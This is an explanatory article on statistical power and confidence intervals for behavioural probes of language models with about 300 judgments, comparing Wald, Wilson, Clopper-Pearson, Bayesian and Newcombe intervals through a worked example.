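# Statistical power and confidence intervals in behavioural probes of language models with about 300 judgments

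## What a behavioural probe measures and where chance enters

A behavioural probe is a set of prompts that a researcher gives a language model to measure how often it shows a defined behaviour, such as flattering the user or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. The better-known capability benchmarks count right answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from nine countries and the European Union, calls tests of how a model tends to behave "propensity evaluations".

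To run a probe, the researcher writes or collects prompts, and the model answers each one. The software usually picks each next fragment of text at random from the likely candidates, giving likelier ones a higher chance, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, reads each response and decides whether it shows the behaviour. Each yes-or-no verdict is one judgment. The rate is the number of yeses divided by the number of judgments.

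Most probes compare two conditions, such as two models or two system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation). Suppose a probe has 300 judgments in each condition. The behaviour appears in 30 responses (10%) in the baseline condition and in 45 (15%) with a new system prompt, an increase of five percentage points. The new system prompt might have caused the increase, or it might have come from the particular prompts that the researcher happened to use and the particular answers that the model happened to give. The calculations below show that if the system prompt made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about six times in a hundred.

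### How often evaluators state their uncertainty

Researchers have mostly not addressed that question. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of them, about 71 articles, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) states that only 16% "report any statistics", which slightly overstates the review's finding.

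The 16% figure is approximate. When a second reviewer checked 46 of the articles, agreement across the questions was moderate (a mean chance-corrected score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). Alignment benchmarks, which are probably the most similar to behavioural probes, made up only 8.1% of the set, so the figure describes the wider field. A result reported without an error estimate may still be correct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, cautions that many of the reported differences may be real. Without error estimates, however, readers cannot tell which ones are.

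The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST's announcement of a companion report, warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results can "fail to accurately quantify uncertainty". The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published that July, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%.

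NIST wrote its draft mainly for capability scores, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes propensity evaluations from its guide. The same arithmetic still applies to behavioural probes, because a count of yeses varies in the same way whether yes means "correct" or "flattering".

### Two sources of chance

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the NIST draft separates two sources of variation: the random sampling of the model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of the test items. Both affect a probe's result. If a researcher puts the same 300 prompts to the same model again, the number of answers showing the behaviour will probably change, say from 30 to 27 or 34, because the model's answers vary. If she writes 300 new prompts on the same theme, the count can also change because some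 prompts elicit the behaviour more often than others and the new set has a different mix.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes the second idea as a "question universe", an imagined pool of every question the evaluator could have asked. The evaluator wants to know the average over that pool but has only a sample of its questions. For a probe, that average is the true rate, the share of yeses that unlimited sampling would give.

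The same rate can come from very different mixtures of the two sources. If every prompt in the pool has a 10% chance of triggering the behaviour, a rerun on the old prompts varies as much as a run on new ones. If instead one prompt in ten always triggers the behaviour and the other nine never do, a set of 300 prompts that gave 30 yeses will give exactly 30 on every rerun, while a new set could easily give 24 or 37. Repeating the same prompts therefore cannot show how much the choice of prompts matters. Researchers at Princeton University draw a similar contrast for AI agents. An agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails on different tasks each time, but developers can target a fix only when the failures are fixed.

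The assumption of a random draw is also only partly true, because hardly anyone has a list of all possible prompts to draw from. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling of items, and that 12.3% relied entirely on readily accessible datasets. For a hand-picked set of prompts, the formulas below describe at best how the rate would vary across other sets built in the same way. They don't measure bias in how the prompts were chosen or written.

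### The binomial model

The usual model for a count of yeses is the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin flips. Write n for the number of judgments and p for the true rate. The probability of exactly k yeses is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The product of the last two factors is the probability of any one sequence with k yeses and n − k noes, and the fraction in front is the number of such sequences. With n = 300 and p = 0.10, the most likely count is 30 yeses, but its probability is only about 8%. Roughly 19 runs in 20 give a count between 20 and 40.

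The binomial model needs three assumptions, and a probe can strain each of them.

- **A fixed number of judgments.** The researcher settles n before looking at the results. Someone who checks after every 50 responses and stops as soon as the gap looks convincing will find "convincing" gaps too often. Lost responses cause a quieter version of the trouble: if the judge can make nothing of 12 responses, n falls to 288, and those 12 may not be typical of the rest.
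- **One common probability.** Prompts plainly differ, so this sounds false. It holds anyway if the researcher draws each prompt at random from the pool and judges one response to it, because before the draw every judgment has the same chance of a yes, namely the pool's average. For reruns of one fixed set of prompts, the binomial model tends to overstate the scatter. In the extreme case above it predicts a typical movement of about five yeses where none occurs.
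- **Independence.** One yes makes no other yes more or less likely, a condition that near-copies of a prompt, or several responses to the same prompt, can break.

The model also treats every judgment as correct, and a judge's errors can shift the rate however large n is.

### The standard error of a rate

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. For a rate it follows from the binomial model in a few steps. Score each yes as 1 and each no as 0. A single judgment then has mean p and variance p(1 − p), where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Variances of independent judgments add, so the count of yeses has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root turns this back into the units of a rate:

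standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so the researcher uses the observed rate instead. The standard error is then √(0.10 × 0.90/300) = 0.0173, or about 1.7 percentage points, for the baseline condition and √(0.15 × 0.85/300) = 0.0206, or about 2.1 points, for the changed condition.

Because n stands under a square root, precision is expensive. Halving the standard error takes four times as many judgments, and halving it again takes sixteen times as many as at the start:

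| Judgments per condition | Standard error at a rate of 10% | Standard error at a rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 300 | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,200 | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 4,800 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

A five-point rise from an estimated baseline of 10% is a little under two standard errors of the difference. Both rates are estimates and can be off in opposite directions, so the difference between them has a larger standard error than either rate alone, about 2.7 points here. If the researcher knew that the true baseline was exactly 10%, she could compare the rise with a standard error of 1.7 points, and it would be nearly three times as large.

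### Confidence interval, p-value, false positive and power

A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Anthropic gives the standard formula as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the baseline condition, the interval is about 6.6% to 13.4%. The 95% is how often the method would capture the true rate over many studies, not the probability that the true rate lies inside this particular range.

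The Canadian AI Safety Institute instead describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions. This overstates the interval's coverage, because both runs have chance error. By the normal approximation, the score from a second run of the same size falls inside the first run's 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the conditions do not differ. If the new system prompt changes nothing and both conditions share a true rate of 12.5% (estimated from the 75 yeses in 600 judgments), a gap of five points or more in either direction would appear in about 6% of studies (p = 0.064 by the normal approximation). Because this figure is calculated on the assumption that the system prompt has no effect, it is not the probability that the prompt has no effect.

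Researchers commonly declare a difference when the p-value is below 0.05, and the example just misses that threshold. When the true rates are equal, about 5% of comparisons will still produce a declared difference, which is called a false positive. The share of declared differences that are false can be higher than 5%. For example, if researchers ran 100 probes of this size, 80 on changes that do nothing and 20 on changes that raise the rate from 10% to 15%, they would declare a difference in about four of the 80 and nine of the 20. About three in ten of the declared differences would then be false.

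Only nine of the 20 cross the 0.05 threshold because of the probe's power, the probability that a study detects a true difference of a stated size. For true rates of 10% and 15%, with 300 judgments per condition and that threshold, power is about 46%. Anthropic suggests that researchers calculate power beforehand, and notes that they may conclude that an evaluation with few questions is not worth running on a given pair of models. Power depends on the assumed difference, and it is not the probability that a declared difference is real. Because the probe in the running example misses a true five-point rise more often than it detects one, a p-value of 0.064 does not rule out such a rise under the new system prompt.

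## The confidence interval for a single rate

The textbook interval used above, which ran from 6.6% to 13.4% for the baseline condition, is the Wald interval. It works reasonably well for 30 yeses in 300 judgments. But it can fail badly, even with 300 judgments, for a behaviour that appears in about one response in a hundred.

### The Wald interval

Write k for the number of yeses and p̂ for the observed rate, k/n. By the central limit theorem, the observed rates from many repeated studies follow an approximately normal distribution (the bell curve) around the true rate p, and the approximation improves as n grows. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. In about 95% of studies, therefore,

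|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The unknown p appears on both sides. The Wald interval removes it from the right-hand side by putting the observed rate in its place, which leaves

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

That substitution causes most of the trouble. The estimated standard error shrinks when the count is low, so the interval is narrower when chance has pushed the estimate down. Suppose the true rate is 10%, so that we expect 30 yeses in 300 judgments. A run with 21 yeses gives an interval from 4.1% to 9.9%, which misses the true rate, while a run with 39 gives 9.2% to 16.8%, which contains it, even though both counts are nine away from the expected 30.

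The formula gives obviously wrong limits at very low counts. With one, two or three yeses in 300, the lower limit falls below zero. With no yeses, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the behaviour never happens.

### The Wilson interval

The usual replacement for the Wald interval comes from *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927). It keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value for the true rate, instead of from the observed rate. The 95% Wilson interval contains every candidate whose distance from the observed rate is at most 1.96 of that candidate's standard errors.

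Calculating the standard error from each possible true rate, rather than from the observed rate, changes which rates belong in the interval. If the true rate were 13.7%, the standard error would be 1.99 points, and an observed 10% would be 1.86 standard errors below the true rate. The test does not reject 13.7%, but the Wald interval excludes it. The Wald interval also includes 6.8%, which the test rejects because the standard error at that rate would be 1.45 points, putting the observed 10% about 2.2 standard errors above it.

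Nobody has to try the candidates one at a time, because the inequality can be solved for p. Write z for 1.96 and square both sides:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n

Expanding, multiplying by n and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic:

(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n ≤ 0

The expression is negative only between its two roots, so the roots are the ends of the interval. The quadratic formula gives them as

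(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z/(n + z²)] × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

For 30 of 300 the steps are:

1. z² is 3.84, so n + z² is 303.84.
2. The centre is (30 + 1.92)/303.84 = 0.1051, or 10.5%.
3. Under the root, 300 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 27. Adding 3.84/4 = 0.96 makes 27.96, and its square root is 5.29.
4. The half-width is 1.96 × 5.29/303.84 = 0.0341, or 3.4 points.
5. The interval runs from 7.1% to 13.9%.

The same steps for the changed condition, 45 of 300, give 11.4% to 19.5%.

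The Wilson interval is centred on 10.5%, not the observed 10%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, writes the centre as a weighted average of the observed rate and one half, with weights n/(n + z²) and z²/(n + z²). At 300 judgments these weights are 98.7% and 1.3%, which is equivalent to adding about two yeses and two noes to the data. The centre shifts towards 50% because candidate rates on that side have larger standard errors, so they can be further from the observed rate before the test rejects them. For observed rates above one half, the shift is downwards. Anglin gives the example of 264 successes in 300, where the Wald interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%.

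Both ends of the interval always lie within the range from 0% to 100%. The left side of the quadratic, divided by n, equals p̂² when p is 0 and (1 − p̂)² when p is 1. Neither value can be negative, and the left side is negative everywhere strictly between the roots, so neither 0 nor 1 can lie there. The centre of the interval lies between 0 and 1, so neither root can fall outside that range.

### Low rates in 300 judgments

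Coverage, the share of repeated studies in which an interval contains the true value, needs no simulation here. For a given true rate, one checks every possible count, notes whether its interval contains that rate, and adds up the binomial probabilities of the counts that pass. For a true rate of 1% and 300 judgments, where the expected count is three, the calculation looks like this:

| Yeses in 300 | Probability | Does the Wald interval contain 1%? | Does the Wilson interval contain 1%? |
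|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | No (0% to 0%) | Yes (0% to 1.26%) |
| 1 | 14.9% | No (upper limit 0.99%) | Yes (0.06% to 1.86%) |
| 2 to 6 | 77.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 7 or 8 | 2.9% | Yes | No |
| 9 or more | 0.4% | No | No |

The Wald interval's coverage is about 80%, and the Wilson interval's is about 97%. About one study in five would report a "95%" Wald interval that excludes the true rate, nearly always because its upper limit is too low. Underestimating the rate is the worse error when the behaviour is harmful.

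With one yes in 300 judgments, the Wald interval has an upper limit of about 2.96/n, or 0.986%, so it just misses a true rate of 1%. If the true rate were 0.98%, the interval would contain it and coverage would be about 94%. At 1%, coverage falls to 80%. Coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate. Because counts are whole numbers, a small change in the true rate can add or remove a count's entire probability from that total.

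Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show the same jump as the sample grows. With a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 observations, then drops to 79.2% at 592, where 2.96/n has just fallen below 0.5%. Larger samples eventually improve coverage, but not steadily, and a researcher who doesn't know the true rate can't tell whether coverage is good at her sample size.

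Direct calculation for 300 judgments gives:

| True rate | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 93% |
| 1% | 80% | 97% |
| 2% | 93% | 94% |
| 5% | 93% | 95% |
| 10% | 94% | 96% |

At the running example's baseline, the Wald interval's coverage is about one percentage point below its nominal level, which few readers would mind. Textbooks offer rules of thumb for when the interval is safe to use, and a common one requires the expected numbers of yeses and noes to both be at least five. With 300 judgments, a true rate of 1.67% just meets that rule, but coverage there is 87%. Brown and colleagues collected such rules from 11 popular textbooks and judged them defective, partly because many depend on the true rate, which the researcher doesn't know.

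The Wilson interval also has poor coverage at some true rates, but they are much closer to zero. With one yes in 300, its lower limit is 0.059%. If the true rate is slightly below that, only a count of zero gives an interval that contains it, and coverage falls to about 84%. Brown and colleagues found this dip at a true rate of about 0.18/n for every sample size, and they suggest a small correction to the lower limit for counts of one to three. Researchers would rarely use 300 judgments to measure a rate of 0.06%, so the dip matters less than the Wald interval's failure at 1%.

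### Clopper-Pearson, Agresti-Coull and the Bayesian intervals

Statisticians have proposed many other intervals for a single rate. Four of them appear often in software and in advice on evaluation.

The **Clopper-Pearson interval**, from 1934, follows the same idea as Wilson's but uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. For an observed count k, the lower limit is the true rate at which a count of k or more has a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count of k or fewer has a probability of 2.5%. Its coverage is never below 95% if the binomial model holds, and is usually higher because counts are whole numbers.

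Thulin (2013) calculated in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that this guarantee makes the Clopper-Pearson interval longer than the Wilson, Agresti-Coull or Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true rate. At 300 judgments this is a third of a percentage point. But a researcher who expects a rate of 5% and wants an interval five percentage points long from end to end needs 329 judgments with Clopper-Pearson, compared with about 292 with Jeffreys.

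The **Agresti-Coull interval** applies the Wald formula after adding about two yeses and two noes to the data, which gives it the same centre as the Wilson interval. The method is easy to remember, and the interval always contains the Wilson interval, so its coverage is at least as high. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found it the longest of the alternatives they compared. At 30 of 300, it differs from the Wilson interval by less than 0.1 percentage points. When the rate is close to zero, the lower limit can be negative, and users cut it off at 0%.

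The two **Bayesian intervals** start from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each true rate was before the data came in. Beta distributions are convenient priors here. They cover rates from 0 to 1 and have two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *k* yeses and *n* − *k* noes, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), so the prior acts like *a* extra yeses and *b* extra noes. The interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution. A reader who accepts the prior can say that the true rate lies inside the interval with 95% probability, which is not a valid reading of an ordinary confidence interval.

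The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0% and 100%. It adds only half a yes and half a no, so it pulls the estimate less strongly towards 50% than the uniform prior does. However, it gives too low an upper limit when there are no yeses, so Brown and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson limit in that case.

Thulin points out that the Clopper-Pearson and uniform-prior intervals are closely related. For 30 yeses in 300 judgments, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit equals the uniform-prior lower limit with one yes removed (29 in 299), and its upper limit equals the uniform-prior upper limit with one no removed (30 in 299). The Clopper-Pearson interval is longer because removing a yes lowers the lower limit and removing a no raises the upper limit.

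Calculated for 300 judgments, the six intervals compare as follows:

| Interval | 30 yeses | 0 yeses | Coverage at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 6.6% to 13.4% | 0% to 0% | 80% |
| Wilson | 7.1% to 13.9% | 0% to 1.3% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.8% to 14.0% | 0% to 1.2% | 99% |
| Agresti-Coull | 7.1% to 14.0% | 0% to 1.5% | 97% |
| Jeffreys, unrepaired | 7.0% to 13.8% | 0% to 0.8% | 92% |
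| Uniform prior | 7.1% to 13.9% | 0.01% to 1.2% | 97% |

At 30 yeses, the five alternatives to Wald give nearly the same interval. Statisticians disagree about what "95%" should mean. Brown and colleagues want coverage close to 95% on average, count too much coverage as a fault as well as too little, and call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40 and, mainly for its simplicity, Agresti-Coull for larger ones.

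Several statisticians disagreed in comments published with the paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too little coverage is worse than too much, and that a computer can find intervals that guarantee 95% coverage and are shorter than Clopper-Pearson's. Thulin grants that such intervals exist but notes that, awkwardly, the shortest kind can give a 90% interval that doesn't lie inside its 95% interval. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, who devised the add-two-and-two recipe for teaching, said they prefer the Wilson interval in practice.

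For a sample of 250, Thulin searched all true rates between 1% and 99% and found a minimum coverage of about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti-Coull. The Wilson interval doesn't guarantee 95% coverage, but it falls short by only about two points at worst in that range.

Clopper-Pearson's guarantee of minimum coverage holds only under the binomial model, which many behavioural probes fit loosely. Thulin acknowledges that even a minimum-coverage rule is approximate when the model is imperfect. Wilson is therefore a sensible default. Clopper-Pearson suits cases where someone will treat the upper limit as an assurance, for example that a harmful behaviour stays below some rate, and would rather the limit be slightly too high than too low.

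### Simulations for language-model evaluations

Statisticians had settled most of this by 2001, but evaluators of language models kept using the Wald interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). A probe with 300 judgments is close to that threshold.

In their single-rate experiment, they drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 artificial data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They repeated this five times with new random seeds. For each data set they computed several kinds of interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

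At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to their stated coverage at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, and note that SciPy, a standard Python library, computes the Wilson interval in one line of code.

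The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, so it understates the problem for rare behaviours and overstates it for rates near 50%. Anglin simulated true rates from 50% to 95% separately, with 10 to 250 observations. Yes and no are interchangeable in these formulas, so a 95% rate behaves exactly like a 5% one. At the higher rates with fewer than 50 observations, Wald coverage was often under 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all did much better, and Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull for its simplicity.

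The bootstrap does not solve this problem. It draws many new samples from the researcher's data, with replacement, and uses the spread of the resulting rates as the interval. If the data contain no yeses, neither do the new samples, so the interval contains only zero, as the Wald interval does. Bowyer and colleagues found bootstrap coverage well below the stated level in small samples, and Anglin found it erratic at rates near 0% or 100%. She got good coverage by adding one artificial yes and one artificial no before resampling, which is the same idea as Agresti-Coull.

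Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, based on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The accompanying Python package, evalstats, chooses an interval method based on the type and amount of data. It is designed for coverage slightly above 95% and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The package's advice is meant for samples smaller than 300, and the single-rate experiment of Bowyer and colleagues stops at 100, so neither establishes how the intervals perform with about 300 judgments. The direct calculations above do, and for a single rate they are exact under the binomial model.

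At 300 judgments, the normal approximation behind the Wald interval is good enough for rates around 10%, where switching to the Wilson interval moves each end by half a percentage point, but not for rates around 1%. Since a researcher doesn't know beforehand which kind of rate she will find, she has little reason to use a formula that works for only one of them. Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They concede that collapsed intervals and limits outside the range from 0% to 100% may be rare in practice, but they treat these as symptoms of a method that doesn't suit small samples, which is why they also measured coverage in general.

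### No yeses in 300

A probe for a rare behaviour may well return no yeses. The estimated rate is then 0%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval is the useful number because it bounds how common the behaviour could still be.

The simplest calculation asks which true rate would make such a result unlikely. If the true rate is p, the probability of 300 noes in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

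p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

or just under 1.0%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so the solution is roughly −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n. Rounding the numerator up gives the rule of three: after n judgments without a yes, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3/n. For 300 judgments that is 1.0%.

The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives 1.2%. It reserves half of its 5% error for the possibility that the true rate lies below the interval, so the upper limit is the rate at which 300 noes have a probability of 2.5%:

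p = 1 − 0.025^(1/300) = 0.0122

With no yeses in 300 judgments, the upper Wilson limit is z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/303.84, or 1.3%. It is also two-sided, but it relies on the normal approximation, which is poor this close to zero. At a true rate of 1.26%, the exact probability of no yeses is 2.2% rather than the nominal 2.5%, so the Wilson limit is slightly conservative here.

The three limits thus differ mostly because the rule of three gives a weaker guarantee, protecting against error in one direction only. That is reasonable if the researcher decided before the run that she wanted only an upper bound. But if she normally reports two-sided intervals and switches to the rule of three whenever she sees no yeses, the switch can reduce coverage. At a true rate of 1%, switching from Clopper-Pearson intervals in this way lowers coverage from 99% to 94%, because the interval for a count of zero then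 ends at 0.99% and no longer contains the true rate.

Whichever limit she reports, 300 judgments without a yes are consistent with a behaviour that appears about once in a hundred responses. She would need 3,000 judgments without a yes to lower the rule of three's bound to one in a thousand.

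## The confidence interval for the difference between two rates

In the running example, the 95% Wilson interval is 7.1% to 13.9% for the baseline condition and 11.4% to 19.5% for the new system prompt. To estimate how much the prompt changes the rate, the researcher needs an interval for the difference itself.

These calculations assume that the two sets of judgments are independent, as when each condition has its own 300 prompts. If both conditions use the same prompts, the interval needs a different formula and is usually narrower.

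### The standard error of a difference

Write e₁ for the chance error in the baseline rate and e₂ for the chance error in the changed rate. The observed difference is then wrong by e₂ − e₁, and the square of that error is

(e₂ − e₁)² = e₂² + e₁² − 2e₁e₂

Over many repeated studies, the averages of the first two terms are the variances of the two rates. The last term averages zero, because with independent samples an overestimate in one condition makes an overestimate in the other no more or less likely. The variances therefore add, even though the rates are subtracted:

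standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For rates of 10% and 15% with 300 judgments each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.000300 + 0.000425) = 0.0269, or 2.7 percentage points. That is more than the standard error of either rate (1.7 and 2.1 points) but less than their sum, because the two errors sometimes offset each other.

When the two conditions have similar rates and equal numbers of judgments, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of one rate. To measure a difference as precisely as a single rate, a researcher needs twice as many judgments in each condition, or four times as many in total.

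The Wald interval for the difference is the observed five points plus or minus 1.96 × 2.7, which gives −0.3 to +10.3 points.

### Newcombe's interval

The Wald interval for a difference has the same weakness as the one for a single rate. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, point out that it has zero width when neither group has any yeses. Robert Newcombe compared eleven methods in 1998 and proposed an alternative that combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates.

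Call the Wilson limits l₁ and u₁ for the baseline and l₂ and u₂ for the changed condition, and call the observed difference d = p̂₂ − p̂₁. Newcombe's limits are

lower = d − √((p̂₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p̂₁)²)

upper = d + √((u₂ − p̂₂)² + (p̂₁ − l₁)²)

The true difference can be smaller than the observed one if the true changed rate is lower than observed or the true baseline rate is higher. The lower limit therefore uses the distance from the changed rate down to l₂ and from the baseline rate up to u₁. The upper limit uses the distances to u₂ and l₁. Each pair of distances is combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, because variances add. Newcombe's interval doesn't shrink to zero width when a count is zero, because the Wilson intervals don't.

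For the running example:

1. The changed rate is 15.0 − 11.4 = 3.6 points above its lower limit, and the baseline rate is 13.9 − 10.0 = 3.9 points below its upper limit.
2. √(3.6² + 3.9²) = 5.3, so the lower limit is 5.0 − 5.3 = −0.3 points.
3. The distances in the other direction are 19.5 − 15.0 = 4.5 points and 10.0 − 7.1 = 2.9 points.
4. √(4.5² + 2.9²) is also about 5.3, so the upper limit is +10.3 points.

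These data are consistent with no rise and with a ten-point rise, which would double the baseline rate. But the values inside the interval do not all fit equally well, and a true rise of five points fits much better than a rise of zero or ten.

At these rates, Newcombe's interval and the Wald interval agree to the first decimal, but they differ when the behaviour is rare. If neither condition produces a yes, the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0 points and Newcombe's from −1.3 to +1.3. If the model never shows the behaviour in the baseline condition and shows it in 1% of responses under the new prompt, the baseline contributes nothing to the Wald formula. The interval for the difference is then the single-rate Wald interval, which has 80% coverage. Newcombe's interval is conservative here, covering the true difference in more than 99% of such studies.

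Fagerland and colleagues calculated exact coverage for several sample sizes and pairs of true rates. With ten observations per group, the Wald interval's coverage was mostly 92% to 94%, and lower for rates under 5% or over 95%. Its coverage generally came close to 95% only at about 100 per group. Newcombe's interval had acceptable coverage from about 40 per group, even with both rates near 0% or 100%. A probe with 300 judgments per condition exceeds both sample sizes, but the 80% case above shows that 100 per group can be too few for the Wald interval when a behaviour is rare.

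Two other methods did about as well. The Agresti-Caffo interval adds one yes and one no to each condition, then applies the Wald formula. For the running example it also gives −0.3 to +10.3 points. The Miettinen-Nurminen interval contains every difference that a normal-approximation test would not reject. This makes it the more direct counterpart of Wilson's interval, but computing it requires solving a cubic equation. In the manual page for the R function *BinomDiffCI*, Signorell calls the choice of method unsettled and says that recommendations are converging on Miettinen-Nurminen. With 300 judgments per condition and rates near 10%, the choice of method makes little difference.

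### Comparing two intervals by eye

Two rates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Many readers treat two conditions as different only if their error bars don't overlap, which is too strict a test. Two 95% Wald intervals fail to overlap only when the difference between the rates exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero when the difference exceeds 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always a smaller threshold.

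If the baseline stays at 30 yeses in 300 but the changed condition has 48 (16%) instead of 45, its Wilson interval is 12.3% to 20.6%, which overlaps the baseline's 7.1% to 13.9%. Newcombe's interval for the difference is +0.6 to +11.4 percentage points, which excludes zero. For every count from 47 to 53, the Wilson intervals overlap even though Newcombe's interval excludes zero. The Wilson intervals first separate at 54 yeses (18%).

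If two rates have equal standard errors, their 95% confidence intervals separate only when the difference between the rates is at least 2.8 times its standard error. When the true rates are equal, this happens in about 0.6% of studies. A researcher who waits for the intervals to separate is therefore using a 0.6% threshold instead of the usual 5%, and will miss more real differences. The gap between these thresholds shrinks when one rate has a much larger standard error than the other. For charts that people will compare by eye, 83% intervals work better, because with equal standard errors they stop overlapping at about the point where the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

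The opposite mistake is to compare one condition's interval with the other condition's point estimate. In the running example, the interval for the new system prompt starts at 11.4%, above the observed baseline of 10%. This alone does not show that the rate has risen, because the baseline is also an estimate. When the two standard errors are equal, the comparison ignores half the variance, and a researcher who relies on it will find a difference in about 17% of studies where the true rates are equal.

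*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tests whether chatbots give users the kind of help they asked for. In one part, the user wants only sympathy, and human raters recorded whether the model gave unrequested advice instead. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 8 of 35 responses (22.9%), with a Wilson interval of 12.1% to 39.0%. The pooled rate for the seven models in the "frontier" group was 8.2%. Because the interval's lower bound of 12.1% is above 8.2%, Ariel and Laban call the two rates distinguishable at the 95% level.

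The 8.2% is itself an estimate, from 243 responses. DeepSeek-V3 also belongs to the frontier group and, going by the rates listed for each model, supplied eight of its 20 yeses. The other six models had 12 yeses in 208 responses, or 5.8%. Newcombe's interval for the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and those six is +5.6 to +33.4 points, so the conclusion survives. The shortcut did little harm here because the comparison group is about six times as large as DeepSeek-V3's sample and adds little uncertainty. It would do more harm with 300 judgments on each side. (The recalculation still treats the responses as independent, although all the models answered the same 35 prompts.)

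### The probability that one rate is higher

A Bayesian analysis shows more directly whether the new prompt raises the rate. With a uniform prior on each rate, the updated distributions are Beta(31, 271) for the baseline and Beta(46, 256) for the changed condition. Bowyer and colleagues give a few lines of Python to compare two such distributions. The code draws a few thousand random values from each and subtracts each baseline value from its pair in the changed condition. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval, and the share above zero estimates the probability that the changed condition has the higher rate.

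For the running example, the interval is again about −0.3 to +10.3 points, and the probability that the new prompt has the higher rate is about 97%.

The 97% is a probability about the true rates, given these data and a prior, whereas the p-value is calculated by assuming that the true rates are equal. One minus the two-sided p-value of 0.064 is about 94%. One minus half the p-value is approximately 97%, but that match depends on the flat prior and the fairly large sample. As Bowyer and colleagues note, a frequentist analysis cannot give a probability about the true rates, because it treats them as fixed and assigns probabilities only to hypothetical repetitions of the study.

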